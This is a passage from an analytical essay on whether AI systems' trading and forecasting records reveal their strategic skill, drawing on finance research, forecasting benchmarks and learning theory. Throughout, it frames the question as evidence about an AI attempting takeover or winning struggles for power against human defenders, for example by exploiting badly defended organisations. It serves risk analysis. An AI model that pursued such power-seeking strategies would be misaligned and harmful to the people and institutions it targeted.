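A trader's lead can fade when rivals adopt the same tools. The AI funds do not seem to have all ended up making the same trades, since the average correlation between the returns of two AI funds was only 0.021, compared with 0.124 for two other funds. This result is less settled than the rest of the study, because the August 2025 version of the paper reported that AI funds moved together more than other funds did.

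The comparison is also with other hedge funds, many of which have plenty of computers and mathematicians. A fund that used machine learning without describing it would have counted as a non-AI fund, which would make the measured gap smaller than the true one. AI-driven funds are still a tiny group, with about $12 billion in assets in 2024 and 2.7% of the hedge funds in the sample in 2023.

A more recent paper, *Generative AI and Asset Management*, found contrary evidence among hedge funds that adopted tools such as ChatGPT, which can read and summarise documents for the people who make the decisions. According to Ivy College of Business, where co-author Alan Zhang teaches, adopters earned about 2% to 4% a year more than other hedge funds in abnormal returns, meaning returns beyond what their risks would explain.

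Firms chose whether to adopt these tools, so some of the gain may come from other traits of the firms that adopt early. If the effect is real, it fits Wang's advice. A language model seems to be worth more to a firm that already has data, staff and a strategy than when it trades alone on yesterday's headlines.

### The Medallion fund

Renaissance's Medallion fund is the strongest counterexample to the claim that machines do poorly in markets. Bradford Cornell, a finance professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, examined its results from 1988 to 2018. According to a summary of his paper by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, the fund returned an average of 66.1% a year before fees and 39.2% after them.

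These figures became public in a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. According to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*, the fund had no losing year before fees in all 31 years. Other accounts differ slightly. CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, gives returns of 69% before fees and 39% after, and the finance blog Of Dollars And Data gives annualised returns of 62% and 37% for the longer period 1988 to 2021.

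The large gap between the two returns comes from the fund's fees, which rose over time to 5% of the money invested plus 44% of the profits. The return before fees is the better measure of skill, because fees only determine who gets the profit.

Neither luck nor risk plausibly explains Medallion's returns. Its yearly returns before fees had a standard deviation of 31.7%, so their average has a standard error of about 31.7/√31, or 5.7 points. The stock market returned about 10% a year over the same period, nearly ten standard errors below Medallion's average. Among thousands of funds, some will do well by luck, but not that well. Nor was the fund being rewarded for market risk, since *Renaissance*, from the investment blog 7 Circles, reports that its beta was negative, meaning that it tended to do slightly better when the market did worse. Its exposures to common investment styles were also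 negative. *The Medallion Fund, Skepticism, and a Failure to Comprehend* (Calvello, 2020) quotes Cornell's conclusion that there was "no adequate rational market explanation" for the performance.

Medallion has not turned this advantage into unlimited wealth. Before fees and with all returns reinvested, $100 invested in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million by 2018. At that rate, $1 million would have become almost $4 trillion, too much for any fund to keep investing in the same small price errors. The more a fund buys, the more its own orders push up the price it pays, an effect known as price impact. Medallion now takes money only from Renaissance's own employees, and it seems to pay out large sums every year to keep its size constant.

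Even Renaissance, which has the best trading record in the world, has not matched Medallion's results in the larger funds it runs for outside clients. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) reports that two of these funds returned 21.5% and 10.7% after fees in 2016, against 25% for Medallion in a slow year by its standards. The gap was much wider in early 2020. By mid-April, according to Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* (2020), three of the outside funds had lost between 7% and 9%, which left them 17 to 19 points behind Medallion.

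Outsiders know very little about how Medallion makes its money. PWL Capital (2020), a Canadian investment firm, notes that Renaissance binds its employees to secrecy. According to the CFA Institute, the fund succeeded by finding patterns in past prices and trading volumes that help predict later prices. It is unclear how much of the profit comes from the learning methods, how much from unusually clean data and how much from placing orders cheaply. Calvello suggests that the source of the performance may not be human at all, but he offers no evidence about the fund's methods, and Renaissance employs many mathematicians who build and maintain its systems. Medallion is therefore evidence of what people and machines can do together, but we can't infer from it what an AI would earn without the people.

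### Whether better models trade better

Comparing weaker and stronger models is a more direct test of returns to intelligence than any single profit or loss. In LiveTradeBench, the rank correlation between models' general ability, as rated by users on the website LMArena, and their returns was practically zero (0.054) for shares and −0.38 on Polymarket. Neither LiveTradeBench nor StockBench found that models built for extended reasoning traded better than ordinary ones. In Agent Market Arena, the design of the trading program mattered more than the language model inside it.

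These results give sceptics some support, but less than they appear to. Suppose that differences in skill accounted for a tenth of the variation in returns over 50 days and luck for the rest. Even if general ability determined trading skill perfectly, the correlation between ability and returns would be only √0.1, or about 0.32. With 21 models, a correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.22, so a measured value of 0.05 would not be very surprising. The tests are too noisy to show whether better reasoning improves returns moderately or not at all.

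The general claim that machines do poorly in markets is therefore false. Medallion has beaten the market by an enormous margin for decades, and hedge funds that used AI substantially outperformed their rivals for some years. But general-purpose language models have shown no edge when they trade large American shares on public information. Hotz's example depends on the general claim, not this narrower one, because the hedge funds he had in mind build specialised systems and pay for their own data.

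## Why a skilled trader can show no excess return

A trading machine has to beat prices set by other traders, including highly paid analysts and the best machines that rival firms can build. Its excess return therefore measures its lead over those rivals, much as a marathon runner's finishing position shows only how many others were faster. A runner who comes fortieth at the Olympics is extraordinary, but nobody could tell that from the position alone. The runner's time would show it, but traders have no equivalent absolute measure of skill.

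### The arithmetic of active management

Beating the market is difficult partly because of arithmetic. Sharpe proved this in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991) by dividing all investors into two groups, passive and active. A passive investor holds every stock in proportion to its market value, so if a company makes up 3% of the market, 3% of the investor's money is in that company. All other investors are active.

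Suppose that passive investors own a fraction $w$ of the market. The market's return is the weighted average of what the two groups earn:

$$R_M = w R_P + (1-w) R_A$$

Passive investors hold a miniature copy of the market, so before costs their return $R_P$ equals $R_M$. It follows that the active investors' return $R_A$ must equal $R_M$ as well. If active investor $i$ starts with $q_i$ dollars and earns $R_i$, then

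$$\sum_i q_i (R_i - R_M) = 0$$

In dollars, the excess returns of all active investors add up to zero. If a market worth $100 billion rises by 10% and passive investors hold $40 billion of it, they gain $4 billion. That leaves $6 billion for the active investors, which is also 10% of their $60 billion. If half of the active money earns 12%, the other half must earn 8%. Active investors also pay for research and trade more often, so after costs they earn less on average than passive ones.

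The proof does not depend on how clever the active investors are, so their average excess return before costs would be zero even if they were all geniuses or all machines.

The result needs qualifying in practice. Sharpe pointed out that professionals as a group can beat the market if amateurs do worse. Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, add that even a passive investor has to buy at the start and sell at the end, and that better-informed traders can profit from both transactions. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, similarly argues that passive investors have to keep trading to match the market because companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, so active managers as a whole can be worth paying for.

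But a trader's excess profit comes from whoever is on the other side of the trades. A machine with a positive alpha has traded better than those people, and if they were careless amateurs, its alpha overstates its skill as a strategist.

### When every trader improves

If every active trader became a better forecaster by the same amount, prices would become more accurate, but excess returns would still add up to zero and no trader would gain an advantage over the others. An observer who looked only at excess returns could not tell that the traders had improved.

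*Skill and Profit in Active Management* (Stambaugh, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show that greater skill can even reduce profits. The managers in the model make their money from "noise traders", whose buying and selling pushes prices away from fair value. Each manager estimates how far each share is mispriced, and more skilled managers estimate more accurately. If 25% or 50% of managers become more skilled, those managers earn more, but if 90% do, every manager earns less, including those who improved. They are better at spotting an underpriced share, but they all buy it, which raises the price until little of the underpricing remains.

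The percentages depend on how Stambaugh set up the model, so they are not a forecast for real markets. The same process may partly explain why AI hedge funds lost their early lead. Competition can't make prices perfectly accurate, because nobody would then have a reason to pay for research, but it can make them accurate enough that even a very skilled trader may show little excess return.

Competition also changes the data a trading machine learns from. *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market*, from the finance newsletter Capital Gains, describes a clumsy seller whose orders would push a share down by 1% in a day. A trader who recognises the pattern buys when the share is down by half a percent and waits for it to recover. From then on, the price records show a much smaller fall. Someone who studies those records later may conclude that such orders barely affect the price, even though another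 trader is already making money from them. The latecomer could be as good at finding patterns as the first trader and still earn nothing.

### How investors' money hides a manager's skill

The most skilled managers may not earn higher returns than the rest, even though Sharpe's arithmetic leaves room for a few traders to do much better. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) explains why with a model of mutual funds, which pool money from the public and let investors add or withdraw it. The model assumes that managers differ in ability, that good ideas earn less as more money goes into them, and that investors move their money to wherever they expect the best return.

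A simplified example has two managers. On the first dollar invested, manager A earns 5% more than the benchmark and manager B earns 9% more. Each loses one percentage point for every $1 billion in the fund, because bigger orders have a bigger price impact and the best ideas run out. Each charges investors 1% a year. If $a$ is the excess return on the first dollar, $b$ the loss per billion, $q$ the size of the fund in billions and $f$ the fee, investors receive

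$$\text{net alpha} = a - bq - f$$

As long as this is above zero, investors can earn more in the fund than in an index fund, so they add money. A's fund grows until 5 − q − 1 = 0, which happens at $4 billion. B's fund grows until 9 − q − 1 = 0, at $8 billion.

| Size of the fund | A's excess return before the fee | What A's investors get | B's excess return before the fee | What B's investors get |
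|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 4% | 3% | 8% | 7% |
| $4 billion | 1% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| $8 billion | −3% | −4% | 1% | 0% |

Once investors stop moving money in and out of the two funds, they earn exactly the benchmark return in both. Both managers beat the benchmark by 1% before fees, but A manages $4 billion and so extracts $40 million a year from the market, while B manages $8 billion and extracts $80 million.

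The example assumes that managers actively invest every dollar they receive. In the full model, they can put surplus money in an index fund and still charge the fee on it. A would actively manage $2.5 billion, the amount that maximizes its profit, and extract $62.5 million. B would actively manage $4.5 billion and extract $202.5 million. Investors would keep adding money until the fees equaled the gains, which would happen when A reached $6.25 billion and B reached $20.25 billion. B would extract more than three times as much from the market as A, but investors in both funds would have a net alpha of zero.

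Real investors have to infer a manager's ability from results. After a good year they add money, until the fund is so large that they no longer expect it to beat the benchmark. Past returns then don't predict future ones, even if the good year was due to skill. Many economists had taken this lack of repeat success as evidence that managers were merely lucky.

In *Five Myths of Active Portfolio Management*, Berk reports that American fund data are consistent with about 80% of managers being skilled enough to earn more than their fee, before counting the costs of running a large fund. That estimate assumes the model is right, but in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, Farnsworth (2025) argues that the model wrongly treats changes in a fund's size caused by investment gains and losses. Such errors could affect the 80% figure, but not the example of A and B, which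 has no such gains and losses.

### Measuring skill in dollars

If percentages hide skill, the obvious remedy is to count dollars. Berk and van Binsbergen define a fund's value added in period $t$ as

$$V_t = q_{t-1}\,(R^g_t - R^B_t)$$

where $q_{t-1}$ is the size of the fund at the start of the period, adjusted for inflation, $R^g_t$ its return before fees and $R^B_t$ the return of its benchmark.

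Peter Lynch's record at Fidelity's Magellan fund shows how a skilled trader's percentage excess return can shrink as the fund grows. In his first five years, he had about $40 million to invest and beat the benchmark by 2% a month before fees. In his last five years, he beat it by only 0.2% a month, but the fund eventually passed $10 billion. The amount he extracted from the market rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million, even though the percentages alone would suggest he had lost most of his skill.

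Berk and van Binsbergen applied the measure to actively managed American mutual funds between 1962 and 2011. Their benchmarks were Vanguard index funds that investors could have bought at the time. The average fund added about $3.2 million a year, roughly half from spreading investors' money over many shares and the rest from choosing shares and timing purchases. Differences between funds lasted as long as ten years, which would be hard to explain by luck. Yet investors' average net alpha was 0.03% a month with funds weighted equally and −0.01% with funds weighted by size, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. This matches the example of A and B, where managers keep the proceeds of their skill.

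Gagliardini, Scaillet and Barras (2022), in *Skill, Scale, and Value Creation in the Mutual Fund Industry*, also found positive value added for most funds. They found that the managers with the best ideas tended to have more trouble applying them to large sums. Percentage returns can therefore exaggerate how much money a trader with a small account could make, just as they can understate the skill of a trader running a giant fund.

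The effect of size on returns does not explain the poor results of the language models in Wang's test. They traded sums far too small to move the share price of a large American company, and they had no investors adding money after a good month. Size matters more for hedge funds, which fits the history of Medallion, a fund that has kept its percentage returns high by turning away outside money.

Value added corrects for size, but it still measures a trader's lead over others, because the trader's gains come from other people's losses. If most traders improve, value added can fall for all of them, as it does in Stambaugh's model.

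### Forecasters scored against events and against prices

People who forecast world events have something close to an absolute measure of skill, because anyone can compare their probabilities with what happened. Prediction markets such as Polymarket also let people compare the same forecasts with a price. AI forecasting is therefore a kind of natural experiment in how much the choice between these two scores matters.

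Suppose the best possible estimate of an event's probability is 70%, and a contract paying $1 if it happens costs 68 cents. An expert says 70% and a novice says 50%. Their expected squared errors are 0.2100 and 0.2500, while the price, read as a forecast of 68%, has an expected squared error of 0.2104. The expert beats the novice by 0.04 but beats the price by only 0.0004, a hundredth as much. Even the best possible forecaster therefore appears to have almost no skill when compared with the price.

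A benchmark called ForecastBench scores AI systems against superforecasters. Half of its questions, called dataset questions, are about published figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, called market questions, come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus and are often about one-off events.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The top-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. The statistical test for Cassi gave a p-value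 of 0.41, so equally accurate forecasters would often differ by as much as Cassi and the superforecasters did. Such a test cannot prove that two forecasters are equal, and the institute called parity only likely.

*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects to the human forecasts used in the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, working mostly alone and with little chance to update. They normally work in teams, which forecast better than individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute compares those forecasts with current AI systems using a statistical extrapolation, which it says becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December.

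A live contest on Metaculus avoids relying on the old, disputed baseline by giving professional forecasters and AI bots the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question that summer, which is well within the range of chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot. The best AI forecasters are therefore very close to the best humans but not clearly ahead of them.

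Market prices are hard to beat. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with published code, examined 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

ForecastBench shows forecasters a price from ten days before the deadline, but its scoring compares them with the price on the deadline itself. The later price is more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the earlier one. Dominus is therefore not quite right to describe these entries as losing to the price they had in front of them. 69 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard beat that price, though some of them were probably just lucky.

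Before the correction for multiple tests, two entries beat the deadline price, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the start as a human reference. But the institute singled out Cassi because it had scored well, and the new test reuses those scores, so 0.004 overstates the evidence.

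*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) used a different method on the same benchmark. Vaticinus, a little-known group that develops forecasting systems itself, measured how much combining a model's forecast with the market price improved predictions over the price alone. Across 25 rounds between 2024 and 2026, language models added about 0.001 nats (a unit of information) per question, which means the combined prediction gave the actual outcome about 0.1% more probability than the price did. Newer models added no more than older ones. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats, or 9%, but that figure comes from only 23 people and 56 questions in a single round.

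Most of the AI entries in this analysis were ordinary language models answering a prompt. Outside teams entered systems that could do research and use tools, and these did somewhat better, although Vaticinus Research considers the difference fragile. The two analyses share data, so their findings aren't independent. On Metaculus, the "price" is a combined forecast from the site's users, so beating it is not the same as beating traders with money at stake.

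Some of the AI systems' accuracy on market questions comes from the market's own forecasts. ForecastBench ran its baseline models with and without the market price. They scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market's forecasts of American interest-rate decisions while relying heavily on websites that track those forecasts.

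Copying prediction markets cannot account for all of AI's forecasting success. In July, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions, which don't come from those markets. These questions may still overstate AI's forecasting ability, because they involve looking up a lot of data, which suits machines. But together with the Metaculus contest, the results are good evidence that the best systems can forecast well.

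The best AI systems are about as accurate as exceptional human forecasters, but only slightly more accurate than market prices, if at all. Even the superforecasters' squared error in 2024 was only 17% lower than the market's. Judging either group only by comparison with prices would seriously underestimate its skill.

Traders can do better than such averages suggest, since they are free to bet only where they think the price is most wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, a company founder says that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He says he could not multiply his money like that again, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. This is one founder's account of his own success, and founders whose AIs lost money are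 less likely to talk about it. Still, if his AI made much less over another seven months, that would not show that it had become worse at forecasting.

Good forecasting is also only part of strategic competence. To choose between plans, a strategist needs conditional forecasts of what would happen under each one. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. Parity on ordinary questions may therefore overstate how close AI is to the best human strategists.

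### When the rivals also have AI

Sceptics can reasonably reply that an AI attempting a takeover would also have rivals, so its lead over them might matter more than its absolute ability. Barak and Edelman, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expect people to defend themselves with powerful AI systems. A trading score would then be the right kind of measure, because it compares an AI with opponents who also have AI.

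This reply works when the rivals have similar systems and actually use them. Forecasting systems are currently close in ability. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models, which anyone can use, are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. If attackers and defenders in a struggle for power were as evenly matched, better reasoning on one side would largely cancel out better reasoning on the other. A side that gave up its AI would still be in serious trouble, but intelligence would not give any one AI much of an advantage.

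However, markets protect weak participants in a way that struggles for power do not. Someone who knows nothing about companies can buy an index fund and earn the market return, because prices already reflect other people's research. A few skilled firms with enough money can correct a price for everybody. A badly defended power company gets much less help from a bank's strong defences. Some protection does spread, as when engineers fix a flaw in software that thousands of organisations use, but an attacker can look for organisations that haven't installed the fix. An AI with no edge over market prices could therefore have a large edge over many individual opponents, which its trading results would not show.

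Competition can eliminate a skilled trader's excess return when its rivals are about as skilled, but this explanation fails if one system is far ahead of all the others. Most of the machines whose trading results are public had close competitors, so their poor results don't show what a machine without close competitors could do. In Stambaugh's model, skill earns the most when few others have it. Medallion's returns suggest that a large lead over rivals does produce excess returns, so an AI far ahead of every other trader should also beat the market, at least with sums too small to move prices.

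## Noise, feedback and what can be learned

To do much better than other traders, an AI would have to learn things about prices that they have missed. Learning a skill usually means acting, seeing what happens and adjusting, so it depends on how clearly results reflect decisions. In most respects, markets seem much better suited to this kind of learning than struggles for power.

A program can calculate the profit or loss on every trade, so the result is clear. Price records go back decades, which lets a program practise before it risks any money, and a trader can test an idea by staking very little on it. The organiser of a coup, by contrast, may get only one attempt, and if it fails, historians may still disagree about the reasons a century later.

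These conveniences suit machine learning, which works best with many examples and a clear score. In Messick's terms, they are a source of irrelevant easiness. Success in markets is therefore weaker evidence that an AI could take over, because it may be unable to learn politics in the same way. The same conveniences make failure stronger evidence against takeover, since an AI that can't learn to win with a daily score and low-stakes retries seems less likely to win a contest it can enter only once.

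A trader's results are extremely noisy, and the patterns in prices change as people exploit them. A capable learner could fail in markets for either reason.

### Telling skill from luck

Investors often summarise a trading record by its information ratio, which is the average yearly excess return divided by its volatility (its standard deviation from year to year). If a record has average excess return $\mu$, volatility $\sigma$ and a length of $T$ years, the average has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. The t-statistic, which counts how many standard errors the average is above zero, is therefore

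$$t = \frac{\mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}} = \text{information ratio} \times \sqrt{T}$$

Researchers usually want a value of about 2 before they rule out luck.

| Information ratio | Average excess return if volatility is 4% | Years needed to reach t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1% | 64 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 16 |
| 1 | 4% | 4 |
| 2 | 8% | 1 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because about half of funds with a true ratio of 0.5 would still be below the threshold after 16 years due to bad luck. Short records can also make people without skill look skilled. Firstlinks, an Australian investment newsletter, estimates a 17% chance that luck alone would produce a ratio of 1 over a single year.

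Medallion's average annual lead over the market was roughly 1.8 times the standard deviation of that lead, enough to reach a t-statistic of 2 in about 15 months. If one of the language models in Wang's test had a real alpha of 2% a year, with a one-year standard error of 7.2%, it would take about 52 years to reach the same t-statistic.

Using daily instead of yearly results doesn't shorten the wait, because although it gives 252 times as many observations, each contains a much weaker signal, and the two effects cancel out. The formula also assumes that returns in different periods are unrelated. *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond* (2018) warns that the formula becomes questionable when one period's return helps predict the next.

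Making more independent bets helps distinguish skill from luck. Suppose a trader's average gain per bet is 2% of the standard deviation of a single bet's result. Such bets make money only about 51% of the time, and it takes 10,000 of them to reach a t-statistic of 2. A trader who makes 40 bets a day needs a year, while one who makes 12 a week needs 16 years. Mainly fast traders, therefore, benefit from having many trials. An investor who backs a few companies for years at a time gets little more feedback than a politician does.

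Skill takes even longer to detect in struggles for power. A strategist who wins 60% of evenly matched contests would need about 100 of them to show that this is better than chance, and nobody organises that many coups. One who wins 90% would need only about seven, but real contests are rarely evenly matched, so a larger army might explain the wins.

Noise doesn't lower a trader's average result. It creates a bias only when people treat "no significant alpha" as "no skill". Over a record of a year or two, that mistake would class most traders with a modest but real edge as unskilled.

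### Weak signals that keep changing

The same noise makes it hard for traders to learn, because they can't easily tell their good decisions from their lucky ones. *The Limits of Complexity* (2026), which examines why a neural network failed to find patterns in financial data, describes a series with an average return of 0.028% and a standard deviation of 3.49%. At that ratio, establishing that the average is above zero would take about 62,000 observations. According to the paper, patterns in such data may also last only weeks or months.

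A learner's forecasting errors come partly from irreducible uncertainty and partly from having too little data to work out the true pattern. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, found a way to estimate a minimum for the second part. It uses a quantity $L$, which they calculate from the data and which tends to be large when a model has many possible predictors and a short history. If a model's forecasts explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in new data, the share that someone who knew the true pattern could explain is at least

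$$R^2_* \ge \frac{R^2 + L}{1 + L}$$

If a model explains nothing, so that $R^2$ is zero, and $L$ is 0.25, then at least 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the variation is predictable in principle. The researchers found roughly the same figure for the American stock market as a whole, where the best machine learning models explain only 1% to 2% of monthly variation. The estimate assumes that the noise behaves the same way in every period. Real markets have long calm and turbulent spells, so the 20% is less secure than the general point that a model can fail to predict returns even when a substantial share of their variation is predictable.

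Better reasoning wouldn't necessarily improve forecasts. Chen and colleagues describe a setting in which many small influences affect returns and the learner knows nothing in advance about which ones matter. There, a simple statistical method called ridge regression already makes the best possible use of the data, so a superintelligence with the same records would forecast no better. It could do better only if it knew something the records don't contain, such as how companies and central banks work.

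Collecting a longer history only partly solves the problem because economies change. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that complex models need long histories, but that old data describe conditions that may no longer hold. Its procedure chooses both the model and the length of history as conditions change. In a test on 17 American industries from 1990 to 2016, the procedure explained 4.9% of the variation in monthly returns, 14% more than the best method with a fixed window of history. The advantage was greatest in recessions. In the 1990 recession, methods that used medium or long histories did worse than forecasting a return of zero.

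Markets are harder to learn in because their signal is weak and keeps changing, and to that extent a machine's failure there understates its ability. A fair test of strategy should still include change, since generals and party leaders also abandon a tactic once their opponents have learned to counter it. The extreme weakness of the signal is more specific to markets, where other traders have already competed away the patterns that were easy to see.

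### When experience can be trusted

Psychologists who study expertise have also asked which environments teach people well. Robin Hogarth calls an environment "kind" if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" if feedback is poor, misleading or missing. His example of a wicked environment involves a doctor in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before symptoms were obvious. The doctor felt patients' tongues with unwashed hands and infected them, so his diagnoses always proved correct.

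*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the distinction more precise by comparing the setting in which someone learns with the setting in which they use what they have learned. An environment is wicked when the two settings differ systematically. Random noise alone doesn't make an environment wicked, although it can make prediction very difficult. Changing environments are usually wicked, unless the learner can work out how they change, as people do with the seasons.

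By this definition, markets would be kind if noise were the only problem. They become wicked when a trader learns a pattern from old prices and then trades against people who have learned it too. Past records can also mislead, because fund companies close their worst funds, and anyone who studies only the surviving funds will overestimate what funds earn.

The historical record of power struggles has similar gaps. Plotters who gave up early leave few records, and a ruler who crushes every protest never finds out which ones would have faded by themselves. Hogarth and colleagues describe a related problem, the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever once hurt them and so never learn whether it would have worked the next time. A trader can get around this by retrying the strategy with a small stake, but a politician who has lost office may not be able to try again.

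*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. An experienced fire commander can sense that a building is about to collapse because collapsing buildings give early signs and the commander has seen many fires. The two psychologists agreed on these conditions even though Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement and Klein for studying the skill of experts.

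They judge that predictions of individual share prices and long-term forecasts of political events both fail the first condition almost completely, but for different reasons. Share prices are hard to predict because they already reflect public information, while political history is too complex to forecast far ahead. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

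Sceptics have some support for treating stock picking and long-range political forecasting as similar, but Kahneman and Klein put warfare in a different category, together with poker. Warfare and poker are highly uncertain, but they contain reliable cues, and the best moves improve the chance of success. If that is right, failure at stock picking is poor evidence about military skill. Kahneman and Klein also note that a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed commercially but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Someone trying to take over an industry would care more about judging commercial success, and the analyst's trading results might not show that skill.

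Their conditions apply to human intuition, but machines have a particular advantage where cues are weak. The article cites a review of 136 studies that compared experts' judgements with those of statistical formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no clear difference in the other 65. Formulas can detect faint patterns and, unlike people, apply them the same way every time. This should give machines an edge over human traders, so cases where they have none are more striking.

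A formula works only if the result can be measured, there are many similar cases, and changing conditions are unlikely to make it obsolete. Markets meet the first two requirements but often not the third, while struggles for power can fail to meet any of them.

### Learning from rewards that arrive late

Barak and Edelman argue that, in training, a learner that can hit a dead end at every step will rarely reach a distant reward. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could return to an earlier position and try a different move, as they also point out, but the plotters of a failed coup could not go back and try again.

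Distant rewards are hard to learn from even if there are no dead ends, because so much else affects the result. Suppose that one decision changes the final outcome by $\delta$, and that each of the $H$ steps in a plan adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise in the outcome is then $\sigma\sqrt{H}$, and the number of attempts needed to detect the decision's effect at a t-statistic of 2 is

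$$n = \frac{4H\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

A plan ten times as long needs ten times as many attempts, and each attempt takes ten times as long. If a learner needs 100 attempts to evaluate a decision in a one-day plan, it needs 1,000 attempts in a ten-day plan, which take about 27 years if made one after another.

Learners can partly make up for slow feedback by running many attempts at once, practising in simulations or scoring intermediate steps, as a chess program does when it evaluates a position halfway through a game. All of these are easier in markets than in politics. A party leader can follow opinion polls, but a rise may come from a promise that later splits the party. A machine that has learned to make profitable trades lasting a few days has therefore shown little about whether it could learn to carry out a plan lasting years.

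### Skills learned on other tasks

An AI might be able to learn about power struggles without taking part in them. The planners of the Normandy landings in 1944 had only one attempt, but they had already learned from landings in North Africa, Sicily and mainland Italy. A general-purpose model could similarly combine what it has learned from history books, negotiations, software projects and games.

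Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, and they expect future AIs to train on about a trillion. That would take a worker 500,000 years, though they miscalculate it as 5 million. They use the comparison to argue that training will determine many of an AI's abilities before it starts work. If so, an AI's strategic skill would depend less on how many coups it could attempt than on how well its other skills carried over to strategy.

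The best evidence on this compares work that a computer can check with work that requires judgement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, based on how long a human expert would need. According to METR (2026), the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Most of the tasks involve software and can be scored by a program. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when their work is scored as a whole rather than by automatic tests. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting levels. Very long tasks are difficult to measure even in software. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of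 eight hours or more and had estimated the length of the rest.

A November 2026 update to METR's time horizon plot added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

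These results support the "growing chasm" that Kapoor and his co-authors describe, but they don't show that skills fail to carry over, because a model can improve at open-ended work while improving faster at coding. The new tasks concern AI research and philosophy and involve no opponent, so they are only indirect evidence about strategy.

Trading has features of both easily checked work and work that is hard to check. A computer can check the profit instantly, but a profit is very weak evidence that the decision was good, whereas a well-designed software test can show at once that a piece of code works. If skills learned on checkable work carry over poorly to other work, an AI could become an excellent trader through practice and still be a mediocre political strategist. It could also become a formidable strategist without ever having enough data to beat the market, if those skills carry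 over well.

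## Permitted actions: orders and prices, or alliances, force and new rules

A small trader can buy, sell, borrow or wait, and none of these changes what a company will earn next year, so the trader's work is mostly prediction. Someone seeking power also has to predict, but can then change what other people want, know and can do. A party leader might offer a ministry to a rival's ally, leak a damaging letter or get an election postponed.

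### Prediction and steering

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. The stock market is an example of prediction, since today's price of Microsoft stock is a decent guide to tomorrow's. The chess program Stockfish is an example of steering, since it checkmates human opponents whatever they try.

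A little notation makes the difference clearer. Suppose a trader buys $a$ shares at the market price $m$, and each will turn out to be worth $v$. The expected profit is

$$a\,(E[v] - m)$$

If the trader is small, $a$ has no effect on $v$ or $m$, so better reasoning helps mainly by improving the estimate of $v$. A contender for power chooses an action $a$ that changes the probability of each outcome $x$. If $U(x)$ is how much the contender values an outcome, the expected value of the action is

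$$\sum_x P(x \mid a)\,U(x)$$

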